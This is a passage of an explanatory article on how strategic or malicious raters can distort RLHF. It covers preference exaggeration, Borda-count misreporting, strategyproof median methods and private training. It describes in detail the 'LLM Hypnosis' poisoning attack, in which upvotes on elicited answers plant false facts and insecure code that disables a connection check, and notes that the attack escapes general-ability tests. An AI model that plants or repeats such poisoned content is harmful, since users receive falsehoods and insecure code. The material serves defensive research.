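A rater can also gain influence by exaggerating, because the reward model treats perfectly consistent answers as a very strong preference. Suppose ten people each compare a formal and an informal style 100 times. Nine of them slightly prefer the formal style, with a reward difference of 0.2, so each picks it about 55 times. The tenth prefers the informal style by 0.4 and, when answering honestly, picks the formal one about 40 times. The formal style then wins 535 of the 1,000 comparisons. If the tenth person always picks the informal style, the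 formal one wins only 495, and the reward model ranks it lower even though nine of the ten people prefer it.

With more than two options, a rater can help a favorite win by lying about a rival option. When raters disagree, standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, suppose two raters prefer four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and a third prefers B, A, C, D. If each rater compares every pair once, A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the third rater falsely ranks A last, A wins only six, so B comes first.

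### False facts from upvotes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person with an ordinary account could make a model repeat false information using only prompts and votes. The chatbot writes the answers that go into the training data, so the attacker writes prompts that lead it to give a chosen false answer some of the time, then upvotes that answer. The attack works best when the false answer appears about half the time, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears and has little effect on one that is already certain.

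The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 were malicious and 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback. The researchers then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts. In the multiple-choice tests, it chose between a false option and a sound one.

| False content | False option chosen in multiple choice | False content in free answers |
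|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65% | Model kept its original answers |
| Financial news | 80.7% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false option 5% of the time for the animal and 34% of the time for the financial news. A simpler version of the attack raised the figure for the animal to 51%. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model stopped rejecting the false statement but didn't come to prefer it.

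The attack on program code is more worrying because it also affected free answers. The attacker's code switched off a check that protects a connection from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Even 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000 did not change free answers about the animal or the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of free answers.

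Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only general ability would probably miss the attack. For comparison, the researchers placed false statements about the animal directly in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false option 97% of the time and repeated the false content in 93% of open-ended answers.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for planted documents. On financial news, 100 malicious ratings had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false option 73% of the time when those ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary ratings did little to cancel the malicious ones because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. On a real service, other users would also rate answers about the stock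 market, and those ratings might counteract the malicious ones more.

The effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, the model chose the false statement about the animal about 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of free-form answers. This effect is much smaller than the one with KTO, although the paper calls the two comparable.

The experiments differ from commercial practice in several ways. A program assembled the prompts, answers and votes, so no user rated anything. In a separate test, though, models produced the attacker's text often enough for the attack to work, in about 43% of attempts with GPT-5 and 68% with Zephyr. Malicious ratings made up 10% of the data in the main tests and about 1% in the most diluted one, while 100 ratings among millions would be a far smaller share. The researchers also trained the model directly on the votes, whereas OpenAI describes users'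 votes as one reward signal among several. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. Removing near-identical prompts might stop the simplest version of the attack. With a limit of ten ratings per user, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings.

### What a strategic rater can gain

Some raters may misreport their preferences to get a chatbot that suits them better, which can distort the model even if they aren't trying to spread falsehoods. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They assume that each rater judges a fixed set of examples and that an answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

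The proof includes an example with two raters and two possible answers. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the total picks A. Suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Their reported value for A falls to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. A's reported total is then 0.5 and B's is still 0.75, so the method picks B. The first rater gains 0.25, and the second loses 0.5.

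In the worst case, one rater can destroy almost all of the benefit to the group. Suppose 100 honest raters each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, and the method allows weights up to 1. The raters compare an accurate answer with one that rhymes, which nobody cares about, but that also has a trace of something a strategic rater wants. If that rater claims to value rhyme with a weight of 1, the claim can outweigh all 100 honest preferences. This result isn't typical, because it requires honest preferences that are weak compared with the maximum.

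No method can remove this problem in general without sometimes producing much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to rules that involve chance. Together, they show that if voters can have any preferences over three or more options, a strategyproof rule must follow one voter, choose between two fixed options, or select one of these procedures at random.

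Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, which is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 to each of them, a total of 9.9. Choosing one rater's favourite gives a total of only 1, whether that rater is fixed in advance or drawn at random. Choosing between two fixed answers usually doesn't help when there are many possible answers, because the compromise is unlikely to be one of the two.

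### A median of raters' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding an assumption about what the chatbot can do. The operator must be able to set every feature independently, so that a chatbot can be as brief and as warm as possible at the same time. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. It estimates a separate set of feature weights from each rater's comparisons.
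2. It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters, and repeats this for all combinations of plausible weights.
4. It chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result under these medians.

Suppose five raters' weights for warmth are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and $-0.5$. The mean is 0.1 and the median 0.2, so either rule makes the chatbot warm. If the fifth rater instead claims a weight of $-5$, the median stays at 0.2, but the mean falls to $-0.8$, which makes the chatbot cold.

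If the method knew the true weights, no rater could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, a small incentive remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain is

$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ a measure of how poorly those comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit if coverage stays the same. This could be useful with paid raters who each judge thousands of answers, but it offers little for a user who votes twice.

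The method also needs more comparisons from each rater as the group grows. The paper's limit on the loss to the group has two terms, of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten times as many raters, each rater must supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The paper's proof that the first term disappears in a large group assumes that the median approaches the mean as the group grows. This holds for symmetric opinions but not for lopsided ones. If 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it $-1$, the median stays near 0.1 however many people take part, so the chatbot is warm. But the mean is $-0.34$, and the group as a whole would be better off with a cold chatbot. The method therefore protects a mild majority from one person's exaggeration by ignoring a minority's strong but honest objections.

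*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats a chatbot's work as many choices between two answers and lets raters vote on each one. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggeration has no effect. The paper also proves that a single model can have the same average effect as following a randomly chosen rater. If all $k$ raters are equally likely to be chosen, each has a weight of exactly $1/k$. Both results assume that the operator already knows what each rater would choose, so they leave out the estimation errors that make the median method only approximately strategyproof.

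### Private training on ratings

Differential privacy can limit a rater's effect without any assumption about the rater's motives. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to all of a user's ratings at once, while *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects only the preference in a single training example.

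A simple way to make ratings private is to flip some of them at random. To protect 50 ratings from one user at $\varepsilon = 3$, the operator has to split this privacy budget equally among them, which leaves 0.06 for each. Each rating then stays unchanged only 51.5% of the time, so it carries almost no information.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, adds noise while training the reward model. At each step, it averages the gradient over each user's ratings and checks that most users' averages are close together. It then tends to drop the outliers, averages the rest and adds noise. The more ratings each user gives, the closer the averages should be, and the less noise it takes to hide any one user's influence. The theory assumes everyone has the same underlying preferences, so in practice the method may drop honest users with unusual tastes.

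The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each supplied 50 ratings. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries from before and after training on the ratings. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, GPT-4 chose the trained version's summaries 63% of the time at $\varepsilon = 8$. At the stricter setting of $\varepsilon = 3$, it chose them only 39% of the time, so not using the ratings at all would have been better.

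The looser setting gives weak protection against manipulation. Ignoring $\delta$, one user could raise the probability of a 1-in-10,000 outcome to about 0.2% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and about 30% at $\varepsilon = 8$. AUP-RLHF still did better than the other private methods in the tests. At $\varepsilon = 3$ with 50 ratings per user, it needed less than half the noise of a method that clips each user's gradient, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ the two needed almost the same amount.

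The guarantee covers only the ratings, because the researchers assume that the prompts and answers are public. That assumption suits paid raters who judge examples chosen by the operator. The guarantee doesn't cover the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, in which the user also writes the prompts.

### Limits that developers state

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update states no limit on how many ratings one user may supply and no rule for weighting users against one another. OpenAI may have such limits without publishing them. Outsiders can calculate one user's maximum effect on Gboard, but OpenAI's account gives no figure that would let them do the same here. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change concerns what the feedback measures, not how much of it one user can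 supply.

Operators can also remove raters they distrust or give their ratings less weight. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this among the basic decisions in RLHF and finds that technical reports often explain such decisions only partly or not at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters can therefore change the results more than most individual raters could.

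*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for ordinary, unvetted users. The operator shows a user answers from two models, one known to be better, and uses their choices to decide how much weight to give their ratings. This should identify people who click carelessly, but an attacker could pass by answering honestly on every subject except the one they want to manipulate.
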